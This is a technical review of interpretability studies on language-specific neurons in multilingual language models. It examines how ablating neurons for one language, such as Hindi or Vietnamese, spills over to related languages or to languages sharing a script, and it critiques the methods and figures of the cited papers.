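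| F1 with LAPE neurons fixed at | Unchanged | Mean | Zero | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, Llama 3.1 | 64.1 | 65.5 | 49.9 | 62.8 |
| Hindi, Mistral Nemo | 66.9 | 65.9 | 51.7 | 66.1 |
| Vietnamese, Llama 3.1 | 73.5 | 72.9 | 69.2 | 43.2 |
| Vietnamese, Mistral Nemo | 74.6 | 76.8 | 45.0 | 41.2 |

Setting the Hindi neurons to zero lowered Hindi performance by about 15 points in each model, while setting them to their 10th percentile barely lowered it. In Llama 3.1, Vietnamese showed the reverse. The Hindi neurons may be active on nearly all Hindi text, so that even their 10th percentile is above zero and leaves them partly on. If the Vietnamese neurons vary more, their 10th percentile would be well below zero. Fixing the neurons at their mean did little harm to either language, which suggests that the model relies on a fairly steady signal from them rather than on how they vary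 from token to token.

The selection rule matters as well. When neurons in Mistral Nemo were chosen by Activation Probability 90p, setting them to zero lowered Hindi F1 only to 63.8, but setting them to the 10th percentile lowered it to 11.9. The 10th percentile setting also lowered Vietnamese to 6.5 and Chinese to 17.0. The size of spillover therefore can't be safely compared across studies unless they use the same selection rule and the same "off" value.

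### Perplexity and task accuracy

Ablations that worsened perplexity also did not reliably worsen performance on other tasks. On XNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Mondal and colleagues fine-tuned both models on 100,000 English examples and then tested them in other languages.

| XNLI accuracy with LAPE neurons fixed at | Unchanged | Zero | 10th percentile |
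|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, Llama 3.1 | 75.0 | 74.4 | 75.1 |
| Urdu, Llama 3.1 | 70.0 | 68.5 | 68.7 |
| Hindi, Mistral Nemo | 76.1 | 74.9 | 72.4 |
| Urdu, Mistral Nemo | 66.8 | 66.9 | 65.4 |

Most of these changes are within a point or two, and XNLI has only a few thousand questions per language, so chance could explain some of them. The contrast with XQuAD is clearest for Hindi, where setting the neurons to zero lowered the score by about one point on XNLI and about 15 on XQuAD. For XNLI, the model only has to choose one of three labels, whereas for XQuAD it has to reproduce a phrase from a Hindi passage. The neurons may matter more for producing Hindi text than for understanding it.

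Fine-tuning gave a similar result. When Mondal and colleagues trained only the language-specific neurons of Llama 3.1, accuracy was 74.9 in Hindi and between 69.8 and 70.0 in Urdu, whether the training text was in English, the tested language or both. Training ten random neurons per layer gave 74.8 in Hindi and 69.8 in Urdu.

None of these scores measures spillover between Hindi, Marathi and Urdu. XNLI has no Marathi questions, and XQuAD has none in Marathi or Urdu. Even if ablating Hindi neurons raised Urdu perplexity substantially, the model might still answer most Urdu XNLI questions as well as before.

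### Indian cultures in a vision-language model

In *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025) searched models that take both images and text for neurons that respond to a particular culture. Their multiple-choice questions concern photographs from different countries and language communities, with subsets for Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu speakers in India. One question in the Marathi subset shows tilgul, a sweet made from sesame seeds and jaggery. They used English translations of every question and answer so that the neurons they found would reflect cultural content rather than language.

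They compared several selection rules, each time ablating 1% of the neurons by setting them to zero. Their version of LAPE, which allowed cultures to share neurons, separated cultures poorly. Ablating the neurons it selected in LLaVA-v1.6 lowered accuracy by 4.43 percentage points on the target culture and by 4.44 on the others. Their own rule, ConAct, assigns each neuron only to the culture on which it fires most often and ranks it by its lead over the second-highest culture. In Qwen2.5-VL, ablating the neurons ConAct selected lowered accuracy by 5.52 points on the target culture and by 0.64 on the others.

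With ConAct in Qwen2.5-VL, the effects within India were small and inconsistent. Ablating a subset's own neurons changed its accuracy by between −3.0 and +4.0 points. Hindi lost 2.0 points (two fewer correct answers out of 101) and Marathi gained 4.0 (four more out of 101). Ablating the Urdu neurons raised accuracy on the Tamil questions by 3.7 points (four more out of 107). Zhao and colleagues suggest that ablation may have removed unhelpful features, but with so few questions, chance is at least as plausible an explanation.

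Ablating the Hindi neurons changed eight answers (7.9%) on the Hindi subset, counting every change whether or not the new answer was correct. Ablating the Telugu neurons had a similar effect on the Telugu subset. Ablating neurons from another Indian subset usually changed between 1.5% and 6.8% of answers. The Hindi and Telugu neurons therefore show some specificity, though a difference of only a few answers could alter the comparison.

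These results provide little evidence about Devanagari, which could have appeared only inside the photographs. ConAct's one-culture rule also prevents any neuron from belonging to two subsets, which reduces spillover by design. The weak effects between Indian subsets therefore don't rule out strong spillover between Hindi and Marathi text.

### Another ablation of Devanagari neurons

*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* tested Devanagari text directly, replacing neurons' activations with average values from another language instead of setting them to zero. In Llama-3-8B, replacing the activations of neurons associated with Hindi in Devanagari but not in Latin letters raised Hindi perplexity 7.74-fold, so these neurons clearly matter for Hindi in its usual script. If they respond to Devanagari itself, the same intervention should also damage Marathi but leave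 Urdu, which uses an Arabic-based script, mostly intact.

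## Hindi written in two scripts

Comparing Hindi with Marathi and Urdu changes the language as well as the script. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues changed only the script. They ran LAPE on the same Hindi sentences in Devanagari and in Latin letters, then compared the two sets of units. Units that respond to Hindi as a language should be in both sets, while units that respond to Devanagari should be only in the Devanagari set.

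The study tested Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B on text from FLORES+, a collection of the same sentences in many languages. It used the Hindi, Marathi, Bengali, Urdu, Russian, Bulgarian, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Spanish and English versions. A program transliterated the non-Latin texts into Latin letters, once with diacritics (marks that distinguish similar sounds) and once without. The Hindi word भाषा ("language") is *bhāṣā* in the usual scholarly convention and *bhasa* without the diacritics. People typing Hindi in Latin letters would usually write *bhasha*.

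Verma and colleagues repeated the whole selection procedure for each version of the texts. They describe the selected units as having a dominant language, but their settings for neurons follow the original LAPE rule, which can assign a neuron to several languages.

### How many units survive a change of script

In Llama-3.2-1B, the sets of units identified for a language's native script and its romanised form typically have a Jaccard similarity below 0.3, for both neurons and sparse autoencoder features. For neurons, the similarity peaks at about 0.3 near layer 9 of 16. Low similarity is expected in the first layers because the two forms of the text consist of different tokens, but the sets stay mostly separate in later layers too. Verma and colleagues conclude that the units are tightly bound to orthography.

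The average similarity is about 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.25 in Llama-3-8B. If the sets for the two scripts are the same size, they share about 20% of their neurons in the smaller model and 40% in the larger one. The paper's description of the sets as "near-disjoint" is therefore too strong for the larger model. Two random sets of 800 neurons from Llama-3-8B would share only one or two.

Removing the diacritics from romanised text also replaces many of the units. Both versions use the Latin alphabet, so a change of alphabet can't explain this. Many of the units may respond to particular tokens or spellings rather than to a whole script. If so, French and Spanish would share units because they spell many words alike, and a common alphabet would not be enough.

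Some of the turnover comes from the selection procedure itself. Romanisation leaves English text unchanged, yet LAPE selected some English neurons, which the paper calls "only-native", in the native run but not in the romanised one. Only the script of the comparison languages had changed. A neuron that responds to Latin letters looks specific to English and Spanish when the other nine languages are in their own scripts. When those nine are romanised, it fires on all eleven and its entropy is too high for selection. Some Hindi neurons may likewise have dropped out of the Hindi set because other languages were romanised, even though they still fired on romanised Hindi.

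The units for romanised languages hardly overlap with those for English, so the models don't seem to process romanised Hindi as a kind of English. Sharing an alphabet does not by itself give two languages the same selected units. But the measured overlap is low partly because LAPE usually selects few neurons for English, which limits the Jaccard similarity. If one set has 60 neurons and the other 800, their similarity can't exceed 0.075, even if all 60 are shared.

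A model might also use different units for romanised Hindi because it can barely interpret Hindi written that way. To check this, Verma and colleagues had the models translate both versions into English and scored the results with BERTScore, which estimates how close a translation is in meaning to a reference translation.

| BERTScore, native / romanised | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
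|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.68 / 0.42 | 0.75 / 0.67 | 0.76 / 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.58 / 0.14 | 0.72 / 0.42 | 0.76 / 0.53 |
| Urdu | 0.47 / 0.07 | 0.68 / 0.19 | 0.73 / 0.32 |

They argue that the larger models understand romanised text well enough to rule out this explanation. The Russian scores support this argument, but the Urdu scores do not. The average similarity of the sets also rose from 0.11 to 0.25 between the two Llama models as comprehension improved, as one would expect if comprehension matters.

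### The same words in a different order

As a control, Verma and colleagues shuffled the words within each sentence, keeping the script and vocabulary the same. The sets of units selected from the original and shuffled text had a similarity of about 0.60, so they shared roughly 75% of their units. Word order affects the selection much less than romanisation does.

Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Korean and the languages written in Cyrillic were especially stable, with similarities often above 0.7. Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't use spaces between words, so a procedure that splits text at spaces would hardly shuffle them. Korean and Russian do use spaces, so the lack of spaces could explain only part of the pattern.

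Shuffling words is a narrow test of grammar because it keeps every word ending and postposition. LAPE could easily still select a neuron that responds to Hindi inflection or vocabulary after shuffling. It also counts how often a neuron fires, regardless of where in the sentence it fires. Stability under shuffling therefore shows that word order matters little, but it doesn't show that the neurons respond to letters.

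### Changing the activations

Verma and colleagues use "overlap" for units that LAPE selects in two versions of one language's text, whereas studies of spillover use it for units shared by two languages. "Script-stable" and "order-stable" are clearer names for, respectively, units selected for Hindi in both scripts and units selected with both normal and shuffled word order.

They tested what the neurons do by changing the neurons' activations in all layers at once and measuring perplexity on 100 sentences per language. They replaced the activations of the native-only and script-stable Hindi neurons with averages from English text. They set to zero both the order-stable neurons and the order-sensitive ones, which LAPE selects only when the word order is normal. The table gives Hindi perplexity after each change as a multiple of its original value, with the result for an equal number of random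 neurons in parentheses.

| Hindi neurons changed | Change | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native-only | English averages | 0.31 (0.97) | 7.74 (0.95) |
| Script-stable | English averages | 1.05 (0.98) | 1.06 (0.99) |
| Order-stable | Zero | 2.79 (1.06) | 4.35 (1.02) |
| Order-sensitive | Zero | 1.08 (0.95) | 0.86 (1.02) |

Verma and colleagues report that many of the smaller model's outputs switched to fluent English, which is easier for it to predict, so the ratio of 0.31 doesn't mean that its Hindi improved. In the larger model, some outputs switched to Bengali. Their explanation for the fall in the smaller model's perplexity works only if they scored text that the model itself had written. On fixed Hindi sentences, a model that gave more probability to English would give less to the Hindi words, and perplexity would rise.

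The perplexities before ablation also seem far too high. The paper's reported ratios and differences imply that the unmodified Llama-3.2-1B has a perplexity of about 2,350 on English, while Andrylie and colleagues measured about 40 for the same model on other text. The native-only neurons clearly have a strong effect on Hindi, but the exact ratios deserve little weight.

The order-stable neurons give more consistent results. Setting them to zero raised Hindi perplexity in both Llama models, while zeroing random neurons had little effect. Llama-3.2-1B also began to mix scripts within words, writing, for example, किरायedarों instead of किरायेदारों ("tenants"). Verma and colleagues did not see this when they ablated random or order-sensitive neurons. The effect on perplexity was smaller in other languages. Chinese perplexity rose by 22% in the smaller model and 24% in the larger one. English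 and French perplexity rose by 12% in the smaller model but fell slightly in the larger one.

The results did not clearly replicate in Gemma-2-2B. Zeroing the order-stable Hindi neurons raised perplexity by 11%, which was not significantly different from the effect of zeroing random neurons (p = 0.17). Replacing the script-stable neurons multiplied perplexity by 2.23, and replacing the native-only ones multiplied it by 0.68. Zeroing random neurons, which should have had little effect, multiplied perplexity by between 0.15 and 3.15, depending on the language and the number of neurons.

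Gemma's outputs did mix scripts in the same way. One sentence mixes Devanagari, Cyrillic and Arabic letters and describes a device as very "простой", Russian for "simple". The word makes sense there, so the model seems to have kept the meaning at that point but switched to the wrong language.

### Which units carry information about kinship

Verma and colleagues also tested how well each unit predicts a language's family, grammar and sound system, as recorded in the lang2vec database. For each unit, they fitted a regression that predicts one property from the unit's average activation on each language, then tested it on held-out languages. Script-stable units predicted these properties best in both Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, while order-stable units had no such advantage. The differences between groups of Gemma neurons were small.

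This is the paper's best evidence that kinship has an effect. A neuron can predict whether a left-out language is related to Hindi only if it also responds in a similar way to Marathi, Bengali or Urdu, and the last two don't use Devanagari. Script-stable units may therefore be the ones that related languages share across scripts.

However, the test is weak. If it used the eleven languages of the romanisation experiment, each of its five rounds left out only two or three languages. The paper also takes each unit's best score over all the properties in a category, which favours chance matches. Family and script also coincide for some languages, such as Russian and Bulgarian, which are both Slavic and use Cyrillic.

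In the Llama models, ablating the script-stable neurons changed perplexity by only 5% to 6%, partly because there are fewer of them. At a similarity of 0.11, native-only neurons outnumber them four to one. According to the main text, the neurons that matter most for generating text stay stable when either the script or the word order changes. The Llama results support this for word order but not for script, and according to the appendix, representations not tied to script are not causally important.

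### From script-bound units to spillover

Verma and colleagues measured each change only on the language whose neurons they had changed, so their ablations don't measure spillover. They included Marathi, Bengali and Urdu in the selection step, but Hindi was the only Indian language in the ablations.

The romanisation result also does not show that damage spreads to every language with the same script. It shows that many units need Devanagari to fire, but not that Devanagari alone is enough. For example, a neuron that responds to common Hindi words in Devanagari would stop firing when the text is romanised, but ablating it might leave Marathi unharmed, because Marathi uses different words in the same script.

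Separating the native-only neurons from the script-stable ones suggests a better experiment than ablating the whole Hindi set. Ablating the native-only neurons and testing Marathi, which also uses Devanagari, would measure the effect of script. The larger model's switch to Bengali is weak evidence that this ablation would spare related languages in other scripts. Ablating the script-stable neurons and testing Urdu would measure the effect of relatedness, because Urdu is not written in Devanagari.

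### Serbian and naturally romanised Hindi

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, objects that romanised text is largely synthetic, so romanising a text changes how natural it is as well as its script. Serbian avoids this problem because its speakers use both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts one into the other. Karne ran 300 sentences through Gemma-3-27B and compared the sparse autoencoder features active at the end of each sentence.

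| Change to the sentence | Jaccard similarity of active features |
|---|---|
| Serbian Cyrillic to Serbian Latin | 0.73 |
| English sentence to English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Serbian to Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |

Changing the script thus altered fewer features than rewording the sentence or translating it into a related language with the same script. An earlier experiment in *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) used only 30 sentences but covered five sizes of Gemma 3. The average similarity between the two Serbian versions of a sentence was 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences in the two scripts. The similarity between versions rose with model size, from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest.

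These figures don't contradict the low similarities for Hindi, because they cover every active feature, whereas LAPE keeps only the most language-specific units. It may be that most active features respond to content shared by both scripts, while the few that LAPE selects respond to written form. Using the last token also raises the similarity, since in most sentences that token is a full stop in either script. Karne ablated no features. An experiment could compare the effects of shared language and shared script, using text that people actually write, by selecting units on Serbian Cyrillic, ablating them, and testing both Serbian Latin and Russian.

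In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) intervened on script in the attention layers, which LAPE experiments usually ignore. They looked for attention heads, the separate parts of an attention layer, that influence whether Llama-3.1-8B writes Hindi in Devanagari or Latin letters. When they copied the activations of five heads from a run on Devanagari text into a run on romanised Hindi, the model wrote Devanagari for all 70 test prompts. Switching off the top ten heads made the model change from Devanagari to Latin letters in 20% of cases.

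Heads identified using Hindi or Arabic also switched the script in most of the other languages tested (Russian, Marathi, Urdu, Greek and Japanese). A model's choice of script thus seems to be partly separate from its knowledge of a particular language. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues don't rule out that language-specific neurons supply the signals these heads use. If the neurons do, mixed-script words may appear after ablation because it disturbs the model's choice of script, rather than because the model has lost Hindi. Ablation could then also disturb languages that share neither script nor ancestry with the target.

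### Script and family during training

Experiments on training compare script and family across many more languages. Alastruey, Janeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Interference Matrix*, trained small models on 83 languages separately and on all 3,403 possible pairs. The models were two-layer encoders, which learn to fill in hidden words rather than to predict the next one. The interference that language B causes in language A is

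I(A, B) = (L_A − L_AB) / L_A

where L_A is the loss on A of a model trained only on A, and L_AB is the loss on A of a model trained on both. If adding B raises the loss from 2.0 to 2.2, for example, the score is −0.10. A negative score means that B harmed A.

Every score but one was negative. Bosnian gained slightly from training with Croatian, a nearly identical language in the same alphabet. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the bilingual ones were presumably trained on less text in each language, which alone would make most scores negative. The scores were also asymmetric. Training with Welsh did little harm to other languages, but Welsh was harmed a good deal by training with them.

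When Alastruey and colleagues averaged the scores by language family, languages did not interfere less with members of their own family than with other languages. When they averaged by script, languages that share a script tended to interfere less with each other. They left Chinese, Japanese and Kurdish out of these averages because the models learned them poorly. Script therefore predicts interference better than family does in these models, but the averages don't fully separate the two, because all four Devanagari languages (Hindi, Marathi, Nepali and Sanskrit) are Indo-Aryan. The Indo-Aryan family as a whole uses seven scripts.

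Language family does seem to matter in larger models that, like those in the ablation experiments, predict the next word. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) estimated how much 38 languages help or hinder one another in models with 2 billion parameters. A score of zero means that neither language helps or hinders the other, so a model trained on equal amounts of both needs twice as much text in total as a model trained on one. The average was −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. Sharing a family also improved the score, but by less. They measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training results.

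*When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023), which covers 250 languages, suggests a role for grammar instead. The grammatical similarity of the added languages accounted for 24.2% of the variation in how well a model learned its target language. Adding geographical closeness and shared vocabulary raised this only to 26.4%. The comparison does not include script as a separate factor, though languages with different scripts would share little written vocabulary.

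In training, a shared script reduces interference between languages, whereas in ablation it may increase the damage that spreads from one language to another. Both effects would follow if languages with the same script use many of the same parameters. Two such languages would compete less for capacity in a small model, but disabling the shared parameters would harm both. The training results can't confirm this explanation for language-specific neurons, because training changes all of a model's parameters and the experiments don't show which ones a pair of languages shares.

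## Ablating shared neurons and exclusive neurons separately

If a model uses some of the same neurons for two languages, ablating one language's set also removes neurons the model needs for the other. Researchers can test this explanation of spillover by splitting a language's neurons into those it shares and those it doesn't. If the explanation is right, ablating only the French neurons that aren't shared with Spanish should leave Spanish performance intact. If Spanish performance still drops, shared neurons can't be the whole cause.

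The test depends on what "exclusive" means. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) counts a neuron as shared only if it is important for every language in the study, and formally defines the rest of a language's neurons as exclusive. A neuron that serves French and Spanish but not Chinese would be "exclusive" to both French and Spanish. Ablating one language's exclusive neurons could therefore easily damage a related language, so the test needs a separate category for neurons that serve more than one language but not all.

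### Specific, related and general neurons

Zhang, Lai and colleagues introduced such a category in *How does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025). They studied two 7-billion-parameter models fine-tuned to solve maths problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Swahili and Bengali. These languages include French and Spanish, and Chinese and Japanese, the pairs in which ablating either language's neurons damaged the other language in LLaMA-2.

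They recorded firing probabilities on worked solutions to maths problems rather than on ordinary text, and scored each neuron by

score = −Σ qₖ ln qₖ − λ max pₖ

The first term is the LAPE score, and the second favours neurons that fire often on at least one language. With λ set to 0.04, the second term lowers a score by at most 0.04, while the entropy for ten languages can reach 2.30, so the second term mainly affects the ranking of neurons with similar entropy. They kept the neurons with the lowest scores (the lowest 5% in the first version of the paper), then counted the languages on which each neuron fires for more than half of the tokens. A neuron that meets this threshold for one language is language-specific, one that meets it for two to nine is language-related, and one that meets it for all ten is general.

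Zhang and colleagues present this as a correction to LAPE, which they say recognises only language-specific and language-agnostic neurons. But LAPE can already assign a neuron to several languages, so a language's LAPE set is roughly its specific and related neurons combined. The advance is that experimenters can now ablate the specific neurons alone.

In the Mistral-based model, the average language other than English has 613 specific neurons and 2,006 related ones. About three quarters of a language's neurons therefore also fire on most tokens of at least one other language. English has only 46 specific and 603 related neurons, and ablating them hardly affects the model's English. Zhang and colleagues suggest that nearly every language shares the English neurons because the model uses English as a pivot, so the method classifies those neurons as general.

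They ablated each language's specific neurons alone, and then its specific and related neurons together. Both ablations hurt performance most in the target language. Ablating the two sets together hurt it more than ablating the specific neurons alone, so the related neurons contribute to performance. They also report that ablating all of a language's related neurons did not significantly affect the other languages.

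### Can Spanish lose its shared neurons unharmed?

That result is surprising, because each of those related neurons is active on most tokens of some other language. One explanation is that the damage is spread thinly. If each of the 2,006 related French neurons belonged to just one other language, and they were divided evenly among the other nine, each language would lose about 223 neurons, or 8.5% of the average total of 2,619. The model might well tolerate that. But if half of the related French neurons belonged to Spanish, Spanish would lose 1,003, or 38% of the average total. A general statement about "other languages" could still be accurate for the remaining eight.

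Zhang and colleagues don't discuss the French-Spanish or Chinese-Japanese pairs separately. They do report that the largest value in each row of their heat maps is on the diagonal, so in the maths models no related language was harmed more than the target language. In the LLaMA-2 70B grades, by contrast, the Spanish neurons mattered slightly more to French than to Spanish, and the Japanese neurons slightly more to Chinese than to Japanese. A related language in the maths models could still have been harmed nearly as much as the target, or harmed substantially but appear unaffected on the heat map because the diagonal value was so large.

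The test material may also matter. Solutions to maths problems contain many numbers and equations, which look much the same in every language, and the models had been fine-tuned on this type of text. An ablation might therefore harm a model's formulaic Spanish calculations less than its open-ended Spanish. A later version of the paper also measures accuracy, but one of its two tests, MGSM, has only 250 problems per language. At 60% accuracy, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so modest spillover would be hard to detect.

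Another of their experiments offers a better way to test whether shared neurons cause spillover. They trained the Mistral-based model to prefer non-English answers that match its English ones, which this literature calls alignment. When they trained it on Chinese and German, those languages lost 37 specific neurons on average and gained 232 related ones. The languages left out of the training changed almost as much, losing 36 and gaining 205, and the model's maths accuracy improved in many of them. In French, for example, it rose from 56.8% to 69.2%.

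If shared neurons cause spillover, ablation should harm other languages more after this training than before. Zhang and colleagues ablated neurons in both versions of a model and found the same overall pattern, with the most damage to the language whose neurons were ablated. They don't compare the damage to other languages before and after training. Sharing also changed fairly little, by roughly a tenth of the related neurons, so its effect on spillover might be slight.

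### When a language has few neurons of its own

Some programming languages are also closely related, so they provide a similar test. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* counted the neurons that LAPE assigned to only one programming language, then ablated growing numbers of neurons for each language. C# and Java, which resemble each other and several other languages, were hard to separate this way. For some languages, ablating the selected neurons did not harm the target language more than the others. The paper attributes this to these languages' lack of exclusive neurons in the top layers, so ablation has to remove neurons that other languages also use.

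In Llama 3.1, ablating more neurons usually widened the gap between the damage to the target language and the damage to other languages. But beyond 12,500 neurons, or about 3% to 4% of the feed-forward neurons in models of this size, ablation sometimes damaged other languages more than the target. A loose cutoff for selecting neurons can therefore cause spillover that a stricter one would avoid.

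*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* reports results for two groups of neurons in the same models. Languages share more of the inward neurons, which move text into the common internal space, than of the outward neurons, which move it back out. The experimenters switched off one language's neurons and measured how far the average internal representation of a second language moved. Switching off the first language's inward neurons shifted this average about as much as switching off the second language's own. Switching off the first language's outward neurons had a much smaller effect on the second language. The more widely shared group had the larger cross-language effect, as the shared-neuron explanation predicts. But a shifted representation need not mean worse text, and the two groups come from different layers, which might differ in other ways.

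Results from *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* support the same conclusion. The paper selects neurons whose activity distinguishes a single language from the others and compares them with the neurons LAPE selects. Intervening on the neurons that both methods identified had the most selective effects.

*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) divided a model's parameters, rather than its neurons, into a core that matters for every language and regions that each matter more for one language. It measured how well the model's representations matched activity in the human brain's language network. Removing the core did more harm than removing any language's own region. The English and French regions also overlapped more with each other than either did with the Chinese region. The paper concludes that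 language-specific effects are adjustments to a largely shared system, with some transfer between related languages. If so, ablating only exclusive units should do limited harm even to the target language. English and French share both an alphabet and a distant ancestor, so their overlap doesn't show whether script or ancestry matters.

### Overlapping grammar units in bilingual models

In *Language Models as Artificial Learners*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) compared overlapping and non-overlapping units directly, but they use "overlap" to mean something other than shared language-specific neurons. They trained small GPT-2 models on one of 15 first languages and on English, which they added either at the start or after 16,000, 32,000 or 48,000 of the 64,000 steps. The later they added English, the more established the first language was.

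They tested the models on pairs of English sentences, one grammatical and one not, and counted a model as correct when it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. In the priming condition, a translation of the grammatical sentence into the first language came before the English. For instance, a German-English model might be given "Die Katzen schlafen" and then have to assign a higher probability to "The cats sleep" than to "The cats sleeps". Priming tended to help when the first language's grammar resembled that of English, and to cause errors when the language was distant. A first-language sentence with the right structure but different words worked no better than an unrelated one, so the effect depended on shared meaning as well as shared grammar.

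For each grammatical topic, they selected the 5% of units in each part of the model that best distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical English. These units were in both the attention and feed-forward layers. They then measured two kinds of overlap:

- the English grammar units that two separately trained models with different first languages have in common, such as a German-English and a Spanish-English model
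- the units that a single model uses for English grammar both with and without the translation in front

The first kind fell as the grammatical distance between the two first languages grew. When English training began at step 48,000, the correlation was −0.37 with priming, after correcting for the overlap in untrained models. The correlation was not significant without priming when both languages were present from the start. The second kind fell as the distance between the first language and English grew. That correlation was −0.86 when English began at step 16,000 and −0.51 when it began at step 48,000.

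With the translation in place, Issam and colleagues set the overlapping units to zero and compared the result with zeroing an equal number of units that became grammar units only under priming. Ablating the overlapping units lowered accuracy more than twice as much as ablating the priming-only units, and also more than ablating random units. They conclude that reusing the model's ordinary English circuitry protects the model from interference by the first language.

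The way units were selected could explain at least part of the difference more simply. An overlapping unit passed the selection test under two conditions, while a unit found only under priming passed under one, perhaps narrowly. The overlapping group may therefore contain the stronger grammar units, regardless of their connection to the first language. Matching the two groups on how well their units distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences would show whether overlap itself matters.

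Neither kind of overlap involves spillover as defined here. The experimenters used English both to select the units and to measure the damage, so the ablation can't show whether disabling German units harms English. It does show that the units a model reuses across conditions can matter more than the rest, which is a reason to expect damage when related languages share units.

With priming, the effect of ablating attention units depended on the distance between the first language and English, but the effect of ablating feed-forward units didn't. LAPE examines only feed-forward neurons, so it could miss part of what languages share. However, priming puts the first language in the model's context, and only attention can carry information from there to the English sentence, so attention may matter less for ordinary text. Issam and colleagues also retrained seven models with the first language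 in Latin letters, and priming then helped significantly more. It also caused more errors, but that increase was not significant with only seven languages.

### Selecting neurons by their contribution to the output

A neuron can fire on a language without affecting what the model predicts in it. For this reason, Le and Li chose neurons by their contribution to the output of LLaMA-2 7B. Their method, CRANE, starts from the model's prediction and works backwards through the layers, dividing the output score among the neurons that produced it so that the total stays the same. Each neuron's portion is its relevance R. Over many texts in a language, the relevance values form a distribution, and CRANE scores the neuron by

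kurtosis = E[(R − μ)⁴] / σ⁴

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. Le and Li standardise the scores within each layer and select neurons above a threshold.

Kurtosis measures how much a distribution depends on rare, extreme values, not how much a neuron contributes overall. A neuron with a relevance of 10 on one Vietnamese text in a hundred and zero on the rest has a kurtosis of 98. A neuron with a relevance of 10 on half of the texts and zero on the rest contributes 50 times as much in total, but its kurtosis is 1, the lowest possible. CRANE therefore favours neurons that are occasionally very relevant, and could miss some that a language relies on all the time.

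Le and Li set the selected neurons to zero and tested the model on multiple-choice questions in English (MMLU), Chinese (C-Eval) and Vietnamese (Belebele). The table gives the original accuracy and the fall in percentage points, calculated from their results.

| CRANE neurons ablated | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| English | 11.0 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
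| Chinese | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| Vietnamese | 10.6 | 6.5 | 14.9 |

Ablating the Vietnamese neurons lowered Belebele accuracy from 0.3722 to 0.2233, the largest fall in the table. To summarise the result, Le and Li use a score called LangSpec-F1, where D is a fall in accuracy and falls below zero count as zero:

precision = D(target) / (D(target) + largest D on another language)

recall = D(target) / original accuracy on the target

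LangSpec-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For Vietnamese, precision is 14.9/(14.9 + 10.6), or 0.58, and recall is 14.9/37.2, or 0.40, which gives a score of 0.47. This is the highest score on these tests, even though English lost more than 10 points.

Little of the damage is specific to one language. Ablating the Vietnamese neurons lowered English accuracy 97% as much as ablating the English neurons did, and lowered Chinese accuracy about four times as much as ablating the Chinese neurons did. All three tests offer four options, so chance accuracy is 25%. Vietnamese lost its whole margin above chance, Chinese about two thirds and English about half. Ablating random sets of the same size as the Vietnamese one lowered accuracy by only 0.9 to 2.0 points, so the damage depends on which neurons CRANE chose. However, ablating the Chinese set lowered Chinese accuracy less than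 ablating random neurons did (1.6 points against 3.1).

English, Chinese and Vietnamese belong to three different families, so these results show that substantial spillover can occur between unrelated languages. English and Vietnamese share an alphabet, but Chinese, which uses a different script, was also impaired. CRANE may be finding neurons that matter to all three languages. Its published algorithm applies the threshold to the target language's score, which would allow the same neuron to be selected for several languages, although Le and Li also describe comparing the target with the other languages.

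Ablating the LAPE neurons changed accuracy in the same tests by at most 1.2 points, and usually by less. LAPE seems to cause no spillover on these questions only because it caused hardly any damage.

Le and Li also ablated the same neurons in LLaMA-2 7B Chat, a version of the model that Meta had trained further to follow instructions. Ablating the Vietnamese set lowered Vietnamese accuracy by 12.0 points, English by 2.9 and Chinese by 2.2. The Vietnamese drop was nearly as large as in the original model, but the English drop was less than a third as large. Spillover can therefore differ considerably between two versions of a model even when the languages, scripts and ablated neurons are the same.

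Written answers gave a different pattern. GPT-4o graded the chat model's answers from 1 to 10, and ablating the Vietnamese neurons lowered the scores by 2.07 points for Vietnamese, 1.31 for Chinese, which has given Vietnamese many words, and only 0.07 for English, which shares the Vietnamese alphabet. In the LLaMA-2 70B grades, by contrast, ablating the Vietnamese LAPE neurons had harmed French and Spanish much more than Chinese. English is also hard to damage in most of these experiments, so its small loss is weak evidence against an effect of script.

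### Culture neurons with little spillover

Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, found much less damage to other languages. They applied LAPE to English, German, Danish, Russian, Persian and Chinese in four models, including Llama-3.1-8B. To find culture neurons, they repeated the calculation on material tied to each language's culture, including proverbs, social norms, literature and survey statements. They then excluded each language's own neurons from the matching culture set and called the remainder "pure" culture neurons.

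They ablated each group and measured the change in perplexity on the cultural texts. In Llama-3.1-8B, as in the other models, the damage was mainly to texts matching the ablated language or culture, and they describe the effects on other languages and cultures as consistently minimal. Ablating random neurons had a negligible effect. Pure culture neurons, which are outside the overlap between language and culture, made up 56.7% of culture neurons on average over the four models. In Llama-3.1-8B, they accounted for about 76.3% of the damage from ablating the whole culture set.

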